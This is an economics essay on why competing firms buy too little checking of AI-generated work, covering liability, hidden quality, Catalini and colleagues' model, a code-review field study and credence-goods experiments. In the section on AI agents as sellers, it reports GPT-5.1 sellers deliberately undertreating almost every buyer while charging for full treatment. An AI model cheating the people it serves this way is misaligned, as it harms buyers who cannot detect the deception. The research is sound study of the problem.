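# Why competitive markets under-price verification, and the taxes and mandates that could correct it

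## What verification is and what "under-priced" means

Verification is checking whether a piece of work or a system does what it is supposed to do. Editors do it when they look up an article's sources, and engineers do it when they read a colleague's code before it goes into use. Checking takes time that people could spend on something else, so somebody has to pay for it, and in a market the amount of checking depends on who is willing to pay. Some economists argue that competing firms will buy too little. Their reasoning would apply to kitchens or aircraft parts as well as to software, but it has become more urgent now that AI systems produce code, contracts and reports faster than people can read them.

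### Checking, making, repairing and certifying

In ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, verification means confirming with objective evidence that something has met stated requirements. The vocabulary has separate entries for testing, inspection and audit, which economists tend to lump together. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe verification as measurement after the fact, in which a person with enough experience finds out, within a tolerable delay, whether an output is right. Oddly, they count a check as production once it is routine enough for a machine to run, such as a small automated test of one piece of code. For questions of price, it is simpler to count automated tests as verification, since a firm can save money by skipping them just as it can by skipping a human reader.

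Production is the work of making something. A programmer who writes a function by hand does much of the checking while writing it, and nobody bills for that checking separately. When an AI model writes the function, checking it becomes a separate job.

Repair comes after verification. ASTQB's *Fundamentals of Testing*, a study text for software testers, separates testing from debugging. Testing exposes a failure or finds a defect, while debugging means reproducing the failure, tracing its cause and removing that cause. The distinction matters financially because a firm pays full price for a check that finds nothing, and it may decide to leave in a fault that a check does find.

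*Certification*, from the US standards agency NIST, defines certification as a procedure in which an outside party gives written assurance that a product, person or process meets set requirements. The assurance reports that checking took place but adds no further checking, so it is only as reliable as that checking. Gaia-X's *Attestation*, which reproduces the ISO/IEC wording on such statements, adds that the assurance does not by itself give anyone a contractual or legal guarantee. A buyer can therefore hold a genuine certificate for a faulty product and have no claim based on the certificate alone.

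### Who could check, and who pays

Suppose a firm sells payroll software to employers and uses an AI model to write most of the code. The company that built the model is the developer, the payroll firm is the deployer, and the employers are the buyers. The employers' workers are not party to these agreements, but they lose money if the software gets their wages or tax wrong.

The developer can test the model on thousands of programming tasks and recover the cost through the model's price, but it never sees this particular payroll program. The deployer can read the code and run it against known cases, but this means paying reviewers and delaying releases. An employer can run last year's payslips through the program and compare the results. This takes its staff's time, and it is wasteful because a thousand employers would each repeat much the same work. An outside auditor can examine whatever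 the contract gives it access to, for a fee.

ISO/IEC classify these checks by the checker's relation to the thing being checked. Checks by the provider are first-party, checks by someone with a user's interest are second-party, and checks by someone independent with no such interest are third-party. The payroll firm is therefore a first party when it checks its own program and a second party when it checks the model it buys. If an outside consultant checks the firm's program on its behalf and under its control, the check is still first-party. NIST notes in its training slides on conformity assessment that a third party has no interest in the sale but does have a financial interest in the checking itself. When the firm being checked also chooses and pays its checker, the arrangement is seller-paid verification.

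Sometimes verification falls to someone who was never expected to do it. In *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (Social Europe, 2026), Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute describes an emergency motion that the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a Manhattan bankruptcy court, which contained fabricated citations and other AI-generated errors. The firm's own review missed them, and the opposing lawyers caught them, presumably at their own clients' expense. Frey also describes a federal judge in Texas who now requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. Whether this rule leads to more research depends on what happens to lawyers who certify without checking.

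### What "under-priced" means

Verification is under-priced when buyers and sellers will pay less for additional verification than it is worth to everyone affected, so too little of it takes place. "Under-priced" refers to this low willingness to pay, not to low auditors' fees, which would encourage people to buy more verification.

Suppose one more round of human review on the payroll program would cost $900 and prevent $1,000 of harm on average. The payroll firm itself would have borne $500 of that harm in refunds, emergency repairs and lost customers, the employers who bought the program $200, and their workers $300. Suppose also that learning about the faults the review found would be worth another $200 to rival vendors who use the same AI model and are about to make the same mistakes. The review would be worth $1,200 in total, but the firm skips it because its own benefit is only $500,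 less than the $900 cost.

The firm bears $500 of the $1,000 of harm from faults that escape into use, so economists would say its internalised share is one half. A lower fee would help, because the firm would buy the review at $400. But verification can be under-priced even when fees are high. Catalini and colleagues expect the pay of expert checkers to rise, possibly faster than their speed, which would make each check more expensive even as the need for it grew. Under-pricing also doesn't mean that firms should check everything. At $1,500, the same round of review would be wasteful because it would cost more than the entire $1,000 of harm.

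### Three separate reasons for too little checking

The payroll firm leaves out $700 of value, and it leaves out different parts for different reasons.

An external cost is harm that a transaction does to people who are not party to it. The payroll firm and the employer agree on the price, and the worker whose tax is miscalculated has no say in how much review that price pays for.

A public good is something one party can use without leaving less for others, and that no one can easily stop others from using. A published list of the mistakes a particular AI model makes in payroll code would be a public good, so each vendor would rather wait for a competitor to compile it.

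Quality is hidden when the buyer cannot tell whether anyone checked the work. Two payroll programs can look alike on the screen even if only one was carefully reviewed, so the vendor that paid for the review has trouble charging a higher price.

| Who gains from the extra review | Gain | Why the firm leaves it out | What would make it count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payroll firm | $500 | It counts this already | Nothing further |
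| Employers who buy the program | $200 | Hidden quality | A sign of review that buyers can trust |
| Their workers | $300 | External cost | A tax on the harm, or a legal duty to pay for it |
| Rival vendors | $200 | Public good | Shared or public funding |

If the review costs $900, no single remedy in the table is enough. A trustworthy label raises the review's value to the firm to $700, making the firm pay for workers' losses raises it to $800, and a subsidy equal to the rivals' gain raises it to $700. Combining the label with the payment to workers raises it to $1,000, so the review goes ahead. The remedies overlap, since a firm that had to compensate both employers and workers would also reach $1,000 without a label, though it would still have no reason to tell its rivals what it had found. A law ordering the review would bypass the firm's calculation, but someone in government would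 have to know that the review was worth more than $900.

Catalini and colleagues put most weight on external costs. They argue that firms that deploy unchecked AI output keep the savings, while the fragility and security problems that accumulate affect others or appear later. They also call for governments to treat verification tools and records of past failures as public goods, because otherwise one firm's errors are repeated at the next. This is in slight tension with their expectation that firms will hoard failure records as a competitive advantage, since a record that a firm can withhold from others is not strictly a public good. The knowledge still costs little to share once it exists. But secrecy may be as much of a problem as reluctance to pay, and a subsidy that doesn't require firms to publish their records would not address the secrecy.

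### Why AI made the question pressing

The case for urgency rests on two costs changing at different rates. Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of having a machine do a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, while the cost of checking the result depends on an expert's wage and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether the result was right. A compiler reports a coding error in milliseconds, but a bad investment may take years to become apparent, and a checker who vouches for it carries the risk all that time. This would explain why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can judge in seconds. However, their account is a theory, and it assumes this difference in rates.

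Frey, in Social Europe, calls the burden of checking a "verification tax", since the net gain from AI is the time saved on the draft minus the time spent checking it. He cites a field study in customer support, where answers are standardised and easy to judge, in which an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14%. He contrasts this with a trial in which experienced programmers working on their own projects became about 19% slower. That trial used AI tools from early 2025, and newer results from working companies look very different on output but rather worse on checking.

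*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set engineers a twelve-month goal of doubling the number of pull requests each of them merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

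Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The saving was in human time, since each engineer was producing about twice as much. Spending on the main AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, which is more than ten times as much per pull request. But $856 is still small compared with an engineer's monthly salary.

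Review did not keep up. Total volume rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of human reviewers rose to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. The median reviewer wrote about three commented reviews a month throughout. An approval without comment is like a certificate in that the log looks the same whether the reviewer read every line or none.

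Careful review did not get quicker either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented human review took about 63 hours or more from first draft to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review.

None of this would matter much if AI reviewers were as good as people. Catalini and colleagues doubt that they are, because a checking model that shares the writing model's blind spots will pass the same errors. In an interview with Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI*, Catalini compared skipped verification to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that create extra work later. The worry is reasonable, but the company's own figures do not yet support it. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull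 requests than before. After allowing for how busy developers were, He and colleagues found that developers who had merged AI-written changes were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. They describe the merge rate as "essentially flat", though it fell from 91% to 85%, and they note that it is not very informative once changes have become easier to merge.

They caution that all these measures are short-term and miss defects, outages and code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality but could not rule out harm to quality. They also treat the company's gains as an upper bound, not as typical, because it has an unlimited AI budget and many new projects. The company may have been reviewing more than it needed to. Faults may also be reaching its customers, whose losses would not appear in a count of merges and reverts.

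## The argument that competition buys too little verification

Catalini and colleagues build their model around losses that grow with the amount of unchecked machine work. They argue that competing firms would check too little because these losses fall mostly on people other than the firm that skipped the check, and because much of the benefit of a firm's checking goes to other firms.

### Measuring unverified harm

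Catalini and colleagues call the harm from unchecked work a "Trojan Horse" externality because it looks like useful output when it arrives. Their formula, with slightly simplified symbols, is:

X = (1 − τ) × (1 − s) × L

L is the total volume of work that firms hand to AI agents. Alignment, τ (tau), is a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the agents' behaviour matches what people intended, so 1 − τ is how far it has drifted. The verifiable share, s, is the fraction of the agents' work that a person can check at a price the firm is willing to pay. X is the unverified harm.

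Suppose firms give agents 1,000 tasks, alignment is 0.95 and the verifiable share is 0.6. X is 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000, or 20 tasks' worth of bad work that nobody catches. Perfect alignment or complete checking would bring X to zero. If neither improves, doubling the number of tasks doubles X.

The formula is crude because it counts work that a firm could afford to check as work that the firm did check, and it assumes that each check catches every fault. It also has no term for how bad a failure is. Catalini and colleagues calculate how fast the economy's capital grows by subtracting X directly from output, so each unit of bad work destroys one unit of output, whether it was a misspelt caption or a wrong drug dose.

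Work goes unchecked in their model either because checking costs more than the firm will pay or because the work can't be checked at any price. A program might pass all its functional tests and still contain a security hole in code it depends on. A deeper audit could find the hole, so a firm that expected to pay for a breach might buy the audit. An automated hedge fund might earn steady returns for years by taking a small risk of an enormous loss, and its record would look excellent until the loss came. More auditing might not help, but a firm that expected to pay for the loss might still decide not to use the agent.

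### How a firm sets its verification budget

Each firm in the model chooses how much agent work to use and how much to spend on checking it. Its profit is its revenue minus the cost of checking, the cost of computing and a liability bill of ℓ × X. The letter ℓ stands for priced liability, which is what the firm itself loses per unit of unverified harm through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation. With the volume of work held fixed, Catalini and colleagues reduce the checking decision to making this sum as small as possible:

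C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L

B is the verification budget, the most the firm will pay to check a task, and C(B) is its total spending on checks. A higher B lets the firm check more tasks, so s rises with B. The firm raises B until another dollar of checking saves only one dollar of liability. In symbols, C′(B) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × L × s′(B), where primes denote rates of change as B rises.

The condition becomes simpler if C(B) is the total price of the individual checks. The volume of work and the s′ term then cancel out, which leaves B = ℓ × (1 − τ). So the firm checks a task whenever the check costs less than the liability it expects from leaving it unchecked. If 5% of outputs go wrong and each failure costs the firm $1,000, it will pay up to $50 for a check. If each failure costs it $100, it will pay up to $5. As ℓ approaches zero, so does the most the firm will pay, even though the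 checks would prevent as much harm as before.

This derivation has a gap. In the full profit formula, revenue also depends on how much of the work is verified, but the reduced problem leaves revenue out. A firm with no liability would still pay for checking if its customers paid more for checked work, so the budget falls to its minimum only if unchecked work sells just as well. Catalini and colleagues assume something close to this, since they describe the bad output as "counterfeit utility" that nobody can at first tell from the real thing, and they count lost reputation as part of ℓ. The result therefore depends on hidden quality as well as weak liability.

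The model also predicts that firms will spend more on checking as the volume of agent work grows, and less as alignment improves. The effect of volume depends on the kind of check. An automated test suite can check any number of outputs, so it becomes better value as output rises. If every output needs its own reader, volume cancels out, as it did above. At the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as output grew, which looks more like a shortage of readers than a growing budget. The spread of AI review there would fit the prediction, however, if AI reviewers count as checkers.

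### A worked example

Suppose each output has a 5% chance of containing a fault that costs $400, of which the firm bears $100. The cost of checking an output varies, spread evenly between $0 and $25. If the firm checks the cheapest ones first, checking a share v of its outputs costs $12.50 × v² per output, averaged over all outputs. A check always catches the fault, and repairs are free.

An unchecked output causes $20 of harm on average (5% of $400). The firm bears $5 of this, so it buys every check that costs less than $5, which covers the easiest 20% of outputs. It would be best for everyone together if the firm bought every check that costs less than $20, which would cover 80%.

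Calculus gives the same answers. The firm minimises 12.5v² + 5(1 − v), which gives 25v = 5 and v = 0.2. Replacing the firm's $5 with the full $20 gives 25v = 20 and v = 0.8. The table shows how the result changes with the internalised share.

| Share of the harm the firm bears | Share of outputs it checks | Cost of checking, per output | Harm from escaped faults, per output | Total, per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
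| 0% | 0% | $0 | $20 | $20 |
| 25% | 20% | $0.50 | $16 | $16.50 |
| 50% | 40% | $2 | $12 | $14 |
| 75% | 60% | $4.50 | $8 | $12.50 |
| 100% | 80% | $8 | $4 | $12 |

The firm in the example wastes $4.50 per output, the difference between $16.50 and $12. If it voluntarily moved to 80%, its private costs would rise from $4.50 to $9 per output, while other people's losses would fall from $12 to $3. A rival that stayed at 20% could then charge $4.50 less for something that looked the same. Competition makes the problem worse because a firm with conscientious owners might accept lower profits for a while, but it would lose sales to firms that didn't.

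Partial remedies work fairly well here. Raising the firm's share of the harm from 25% to 50% recovers $2.50 of the $4.50 loss, because the first checks the firm adds are the cheapest. Checking everything would cost $12.50, only 50 cents more than the optimum. But that result depends heavily on the numbers. If the hardest checks cost $100 instead of $25, checking everything would cost $50 per output, which is worse than checking nothing and accepting the $20 of harm.

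More reliable AI would shrink the problem without removing it. If the fault rate fell to 2%, the firm would check 8% of outputs instead of the optimal 32%, and the waste would drop from $4.50 to $0.72 per output. Total waste would be unchanged if the firm also produced 6.25 times as many outputs.

A charge of $300 on each escaped fault would lead the firm to check 80%, because each one would then cost it the full $400. *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max* (2026) applies the same structure to an employee deciding how carefully to verify work. The employee weighs the effort against an expected fine, but the best choice for society depends on weighing it against the damage that a defect does to others.

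### When firms share the benefits of checking

The second mechanism Catalini and colleagues describe is the spread of knowledge between firms. A firm that checks its agents' work produces precedents, tools and safety lessons that make checking easier for everyone else, so it pays for all of the work but gets only a small part of the benefit.

To formalise this, they imagine a continuum of firms, meaning infinitely many firms that are each infinitely small. Economists often use a continuum to represent a market in which no single firm matters. Each firm chooses an effort v at a cost k(v), and each additional unit of effort costs more than the one before. The efforts add up to V, which raises the verifiable share s for the whole economy. Each firm internalises a fraction θ (theta) of the social cost of unverified harm. They give the equilibrium as:

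k′(v) = θ × (1 − τ) × L × (the increase in s per unit of V)

The left side is the cost of a little more effort, and the right side is the part of the benefit that the firm counts. A planner who cared about everyone would set θ to 1. Any θ below 1 leads to less effort, and at zero the firms make none.

This condition doesn't follow from the set-up. If there are infinitely many firms, one firm's effort has no effect on V, s or the harm. A firm that raised its effort would pay k(v) and see no change in its liability bill, so its best choice would be zero effort even if θ were 1. Firms would still check too little, by an even wider margin, but making each firm pay a larger fraction of the total harm would change nothing, since no single firm could reduce that total.

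The internalised fraction makes sense if the number of firms is finite. With ten equal firms, each controls a tenth of the average effort, and if they split the total harm equally, θ is 0.1. Raising θ to 1 would mean charging every firm for the entire harm, so together they would pay ten times its cost. Few legislatures would agree to that, and many firms would presumably leave the market before paying it.

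It also makes sense if someone can trace each harm to the firm that caused it. θ is then the fraction of the harm from its own escaped faults that a firm pays for, as in the worked example, and the number of firms no longer matters. This is the most natural reading for a court. But it makes the second mechanism the same as the first, because the problem is then uncompensated harm and no longer involves the benefit to other firms.

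θ could also be a payment for effort. A government could pay each firm a fraction θ of what its checking is worth to everyone. Tiny firms would respond to this payment as tiny farms respond to the price of wheat. This fits the equation well, but it is a subsidy, and people don't get paid for being careful under liability law.

Other models with small decision-makers avoid the difficulty and stay consistent by setting the internalised fraction of the shared risk to zero. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, also assumes a continuum of firms, and each takes the probability of a common loss as given when it invests in AI. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) treats society's capacity to verify as a public good, and its decision-makers likewise ignore their own effect on systemic fragility.

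Catalini and colleagues describe these parts of their paper as a sketch and promise the full formal treatment in an updated version. The latest revision in IDEAS, a catalogue of economics papers, is from February 2026. The paper's page at their MIT laboratory still lists it as a working paper, with no update. Unless a newer version exists elsewhere, they have yet to explain what θ means in a continuum.

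### A tipping point without numbers

Catalini and colleagues go further and argue that deploying agents can do more harm than good. The verifiable part of each additional agent's work adds output, while the part that is both unverified and misaligned drains resources. Below some critical level of alignment, the drain exceeds the added output.

Suppose an agent whose work was fully verifiable would add 0.3 units of output. If half of its work is verifiable, it adds 0.15 and drains 0.5 × (1 − τ), where τ is its alignment, so it breaks even at an alignment of 0.7. If only a quarter is verifiable, it adds 0.075 and drains 0.75 × (1 − τ), so the break-even point rises to 0.9. An unchanged agent with an alignment of 0.8 would therefore go from useful to harmful because people had become less able to check its work.

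The idea is useful, but the paper does not show which side of the threshold a real economy is on, because Catalini and colleagues do not use data to set the model's values for alignment, the verifiable share and priced liability. Their core model also takes the wage of expert checkers as given, so it leaves out the possibility that higher pay would attract more people into checking. They assume that when AI checks AI, shared blind spots multiply the drift by a number much larger than 1, but they do not estimate that number.

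The threshold formula also appears to contain an algebraic error. Labour accounts for only part of output in the paper's production function, but the formula omits this factor when calculating each agent's contribution. Including it would lower that contribution and raise the critical level of alignment. This would slightly strengthen the paper's warning, but the apparent error is also a reason not to rely heavily on the exact threshold.

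### The argument in four premises

The case does not depend on these equations. It can be put as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Buyers cannot see how much checking went into what they buy.
2. Some of the benefits of one firm's checking go to other firms, which do not pay for them.
3. Some of the harm from escaped faults falls on people outside the sale.
4. Liability is incomplete, so the responsible firm pays for less than the full harm.

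Therefore competing firms buy less verification than it is worth to everyone affected.

Only premise 2 is enough on its own to support the conclusion. Suppose the extra review of the payroll program cost $1,100, and the vendor had to compensate its customers and their workers in full. The review would save the vendor only $1,000, so the vendor would skip it. But the review would be worth $1,200 in total, including $200 to rival vendors who learn from it, and liability for harm doesn't reward the vendor for that gain.

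Hidden quality leads firms to verify too little only if their liability is incomplete (premise 4). A firm that refunded every loss in full would have the right incentive to check even if its customers couldn't judge quality. The same is true of harm to outsiders, because a firm that fully compensated them would count their losses as its own. Either hidden quality or harm to outsiders is therefore enough when combined with premise 4.

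Incomplete liability doesn't by itself cause too little checking either. In the worked example, suppose the $300 that the firm doesn't bear fell entirely on buyers who could see which outputs had passed a check. They would pay up to $15 more for a checked output (5% of $300). Adding the firm's own $5 makes a check worth up to $20 to the firm, so it would check 80% of outputs without any change in the law.

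In practice, premise 4 is true so often that hidden quality and harm to outsiders can each look sufficient on its own. Many losses are too small to sue over, appear years later, or have no obvious culprit. Experiments are needed to measure how little buyers can tell about quality.

Premise 2 would mostly not apply to a monopolist, which would have no rivals to benefit from its discoveries, but a monopolist would have the same reason as a competitive firm to ignore harm to outsiders. The premises imply that firms check too little, but not by how much. They also assume that nothing gives firms an offsetting reason to check more.

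### What the argument implies for policy

Catalini and colleagues think slowing automation is futile. As MIT Sloan summarizes their advice, it is more realistic to build verification into how people use these systems, with tools that monitor outputs and humans who step in when needed. Their main proposal for government is to raise ℓ. Firms that run commercial agents above a set level of autonomy would have to post financial guarantees, through compulsory insurance or capital requirements, in proportion to their scale and potential harm. Governments would also pay for shared knowledge, including registries of outcomes, certified datasets and independent testers who publish what they find.

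They argue that strict liability, compulsory insurance, audit trails and tamper-proof records of how an output was made all make firms account for the risks they create. But none of these rewards a firm for teaching its rivals, so the public funding would still serve a separate purpose.

Insurers cannot set a premium without knowing how often agents fail and how much the failures cost, so Catalini and colleagues want governments to require standard incident reports and auditable records. They concede that even then, private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic effects of very advanced AI. If so, liability would be hardest to price for the largest harms.

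## Buyers who cannot see whether work was checked

The argument's first premise is that buyers cannot see how much checking went into what they buy. This is truer of some goods than others, and economists classify goods by when, if ever, buyers can judge their quality.

### What a buyer can judge, and when

In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011) give clothes as an example of a search good, which a buyer can inspect before paying. Wine is an experience good, because the buyer learns its quality by drinking it. A credence good leaves the buyer unsure even after using it. They classify car repairs, medical treatment and software as credence goods, since customers may see that a problem has gone away without knowing whether a cheaper job would have fixed it. Other economists use the term for goods whose history doesn't show in the product, such as organic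 food or tuna caught without harming dolphins. Software checking is similar, since it often leaves no visible trace in the finished program.

AI-written code is partly an experience good and partly a credence good. An employer who buys payroll software finds out on payday if the wages are wrong, so the everyday arithmetic is an experience good. Security is a credence feature, because a program with a security hole runs normally until someone exploits the hole.

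Whether buyers can check legal research depends on who they are. Lawyers can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists, so for them a citation is close to a search good. Most clients have to take the whole brief on trust. A client who loses can't tell from the result whether the lawyer missed a precedent or the case was weak.

Claims about the safety of an AI model are the hardest to judge from use. Suppose a developer claims that its model fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, but the true rate is once in 10,000. A customer who uses it 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, compared with 99% if the claim were true. The customer would need roughly 300,000 uses without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was as low as the developer claimed.

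Buyers have often treated polish as a sign of care, and AI makes that sign less reliable. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models job applicants who can use AI to write their applications. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so a good letter can become poorer evidence of ability, or stronger applicants may have to produce something much more elaborate to stand out. An employer can still learn from a supervised work trial, where AI is less help. Tidy code and thorough documentation are presumably just as easy to imitate, though the model isn't about software vendors.

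### How the careful seller loses

George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) explains how good products can disappear from a market when buyers cannot see their quality. His main example was the used car, whose owner knows its faults better than any buyer does.

The same reasoning applies to checking. Suppose a payroll program costs a vendor $500 to supply without review and $700 with it. Employers would pay $600 for an unreviewed program and $1,000 for a reviewed one, if they could tell them apart. Review adds $400 of value for $200, so it is worth doing. But suppose employers can't tell, and half of the vendors review their programs:

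1. Employers pay $800, the average of the two values.
2. A vendor that reviews earns $100 per sale, and one that doesn't earns $300.
3. Some careful vendors stop reviewing or leave the market. Once only a quarter of programs are reviewed, employers pay $700 and a careful vendor earns nothing.
4. If the share falls any further, careful vendors lose money on every sale. When the last of them gives up, the price settles at $600.

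Each sale now produces $200 less value than it could have. This can happen without any vendor lying, and employers estimate average quality correctly at every step.

With many grades of quality, trade can stop altogether. Suppose the values owners place on their cars are spread evenly from $0 to $2,000, and buyers would value each car at one and a half times as much. At a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $500 to its owner and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. The same thing happens at every other price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

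The argument assumes that buyers can judge sellers only by the average. Real buyers may remember who cheated them, compare several sellers or see a record of the work. Experiments can add these sources of information one at a time.

### A market with three ways to cheat

Researchers study credence goods with a game. A buyer has either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and doesn't know which. Solving it is worth 10 to the buyer. One treatment costs the seller 2 and solves only small problems, while another costs 6 and solves both. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer then either enters the market or stays out and collects 1.6. If the buyer enters, the seller learns which problem it is, chooses a treatment and charges one of the two prices.

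In software, the cheap treatment could be an unreviewed AI draft and the expensive one a thoroughly reviewed draft. Only the vendor can tell which jobs need the review. Skipping a review that the job needed is undertreatment, billing for a review that never happened is overcharging, and reviewing a trivial job is overtreatment.

Two rules limit the cheating. Under *liability*, the seller must solve the problem. Under *verifiability*, the buyer can see which treatment the seller provided, so the seller has to charge the price for that treatment. The buyer still doesn't know which treatment the problem required. Verifiability is like a trustworthy log of whether a review took place.

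Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, work out what purely self-interested players would do when four sellers compete for four buyers. Without rules, a seller always provides the cheap treatment and charges the higher price. That treatment solves half of the problems, so a buyer's expected payoff is 5 minus the price. Buyers get 1.6 if they stay out, and prices are whole numbers, so they will pay at most 3.

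Under verifiability, buyers can work out a seller's intentions from its profit on each treatment. A seller that charges 3 for one treatment and 7 for the other makes a profit of 1 either way, so it has no reason to cheat. Under liability, sellers always charge the higher price, and competition pushes that price down to 5.

| Rule | Price of cheap treatment | Price of expensive treatment | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain | Total for four buyers and four sellers |
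|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any, up to 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Verifiability | 3 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 24 |
| Liability | Any, up to 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 24 |

Correct treatment costs 4 on average and produces 10, a gain of 6 per buyer, while the cheap treatment costs 2 and produces 5 on average, a gain of 3. In theory, then, a reliable log of the work works as well as a duty to do it correctly.

### What people did

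Dulleck and colleagues tested this on 936 students, who earned about €14 each. They ran 16 versions of the market, one for each combination of with or without liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Each group had four buyers and four sellers, who kept their roles for 16 rounds. Buyers in the reputation versions could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, but didn't learn how those sellers had treated other buyers. Competition let buyers choose among all four sellers instead of facing one at random.

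Sellers in this experiment could also earn 1.6 by not trading, which changes the prediction for a market with neither rules nor competition. A buyer will pay at most 3, which leaves the seller only 1, so there should be no trade.

The table shows each market's efficiency, which is the percentage of the possible gains from trade that it achieved. Gains are earnings above what people would have made by staying out of the market.

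| | Neither | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 18% | 27% | 13% | 14% |
| Verifiability | 16% | 30% | 34% | 46% |
| Liability | 84% | 72% | 92% | 96% |
| Liability and verifiability | 81% | 71% | 88% | 93% |

Liability had by far the largest effect. In markets without reputation or competition, it raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 82%. But liability in the experiment was perfect, because sellers could not leave a big problem unsolved. Nobody had to discover the fault, prove who caused it or collect the money, so these figures are better read as an upper limit on what a liability law could achieve.

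Verifiability alone did not reduce undertreatment. Sellers undertreated 60% of the buyers with big problems, compared with 53% when there were no rules. This happened because about 95% of the price pairs under verifiability gave sellers a larger profit on the cheap treatment than on the expensive one, and buyers accepted many of these pairs. The most common pair was 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one, which gave the seller a profit of 4 on the cheap treatment and 2 on the expensive one. This pair looks fair and would split the gains evenly if sellers were honest.

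When there were no rules, reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% and more buyers traded, but it didn't reduce undertreatment. Competition lowered the average price paid from 7.08 to 5.35 and brought in more buyers, but the work was no better, and sellers undertreated 73% of big problems. This fits the claim by Catalini and colleagues that competition doesn't correct under-checking, although the experiment shows this only for hidden quality.

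Verifiability, reputation and competition worked better together, reaching 46% efficiency, but this was still far below the 84% that liability achieved without reputation or competition.

Without liability or competition, buyers earned about 1 per round, less than the 1.6 they could have had by staying out. They kept trading partly because some sellers were honest. Even with no rules, 27% of sellers provided the right treatment in all 16 rounds. The theory doesn't account for these sellers, who are probably why the market didn't collapse as predicted.

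The experiment also gave buyers more information than many real markets do. They saw their earnings after every round, so they knew at once if a seller had failed to solve their problem. Someone who buys unreviewed code may not find out for years that it is faulty.

### The same market with AI agents

Erlei and Meub ran the competitive version with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, as both buyers and sellers. They gave the sellers one of four instructions: no stated goal, maximise your own payoff, care only about fairness between yourself and the buyer, or maximise the two payoffs combined. They simulated 600 single-round markets, 50 for each combination of rule and instruction, and then 240 markets of 16 rounds each, with and without reputation. They left liability out of the longer markets because it had already worked in a single round.

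In the single-round markets without rules, buyers avoided every type of seller except those maximising the combined payoff, and they were right to do so. Sellers with no stated goal, for example, charged about 8 for the expensive treatment but always intended to provide the cheap one, so a buyer could expect to lose 3. Adding a liability rule brought every buyer into the market.

Over 16 rounds, prices fell and most buyers entered. The table compares sellers that had no stated goal with the human sellers. The undertreatment figures are percentages of big problems.

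| Competitive market, 16 rounds | Human buyers who traded | AI buyers who traded | Human undertreatment | AI undertreatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 73% | 77% | 73% | almost 100% |
| Reputation | 85% | 88% | 64% | 87% |
| Verifiability | 88% | 99% | 53% | 100% |
| Verifiability and reputation | 93% | almost 100% | 36% | 99% |

Verifiability helped less than among humans because neither side used the information it provided. Buyers looked at how high the prices were and ignored which treatment was more profitable for the seller. In the single-round markets, they accepted prices of about 4 and 7, which reward undertreatment, and refused 5 and 9, which don't. Refusing was a good decision because the sellers charging 5 and 9 intended to cheat anyway, but buyers could not have told this from the prices.

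Reputation helped little because buyers returned to sellers who had cheated them, provided the price was low, so sellers lost very little business by cheating. The sellers who attracted any customers had about three each, roughly twice as many as successful human sellers did.

The income figures from these simulations are less reliable than the fraud rates. If every seller undertreats, a market can average at most 12 per round. Yet one set of self-interested sellers undertreated almost everyone while their markets earned about 15. That could happen if fewer than half of the buyers drew big problems, but the mismatch makes comparisons of income between conditions doubtful. The results also come from a single model, which was prompted to stay in character as a participant in an experiment.

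The instructions mattered much more than the market rules. Sellers told to care only about fairness undertreated no more than 5% of big problems in any condition. Under verifiability, they also earned more than selfish sellers (without reputation, about 0.85 per round compared with 0.54). Without rules, fairness earned them nothing. A firm choosing instructions for its AI agent would therefore have a commercial reason to make it honest under verifiability, but not in a market without rules.

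### Letting buyers see the instructions

Human sellers can't show buyers their motives, but a firm could in principle publish what it has told its AI agent to do. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested this in single-round markets with human buyers. Human sellers could make their own decisions or delegate them to an AI model, and some could choose the model's objective.

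Many more sellers delegated when they could choose the objective. The two most popular choices were maximising the combined payoff and maximising the seller's own. When buyers could see the choice, sellers with generous objectives took business from sellers with selfish objectives and from humans who hadn't delegated. These markets became more efficient than markets with only human players, even without liability or verifiability. The improvement disappeared when the objective was hidden.

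This result is more hopeful than those from the simulations with AI on both sides, and it suggests that some buyers can use information about a seller's intentions if it is simple enough. The result depends on the AI following the objective that buyers see. Erlei notes that disclosure may need some regulation to be credible. A vendor could easily publish an instruction to check every tax calculation and run a different one.

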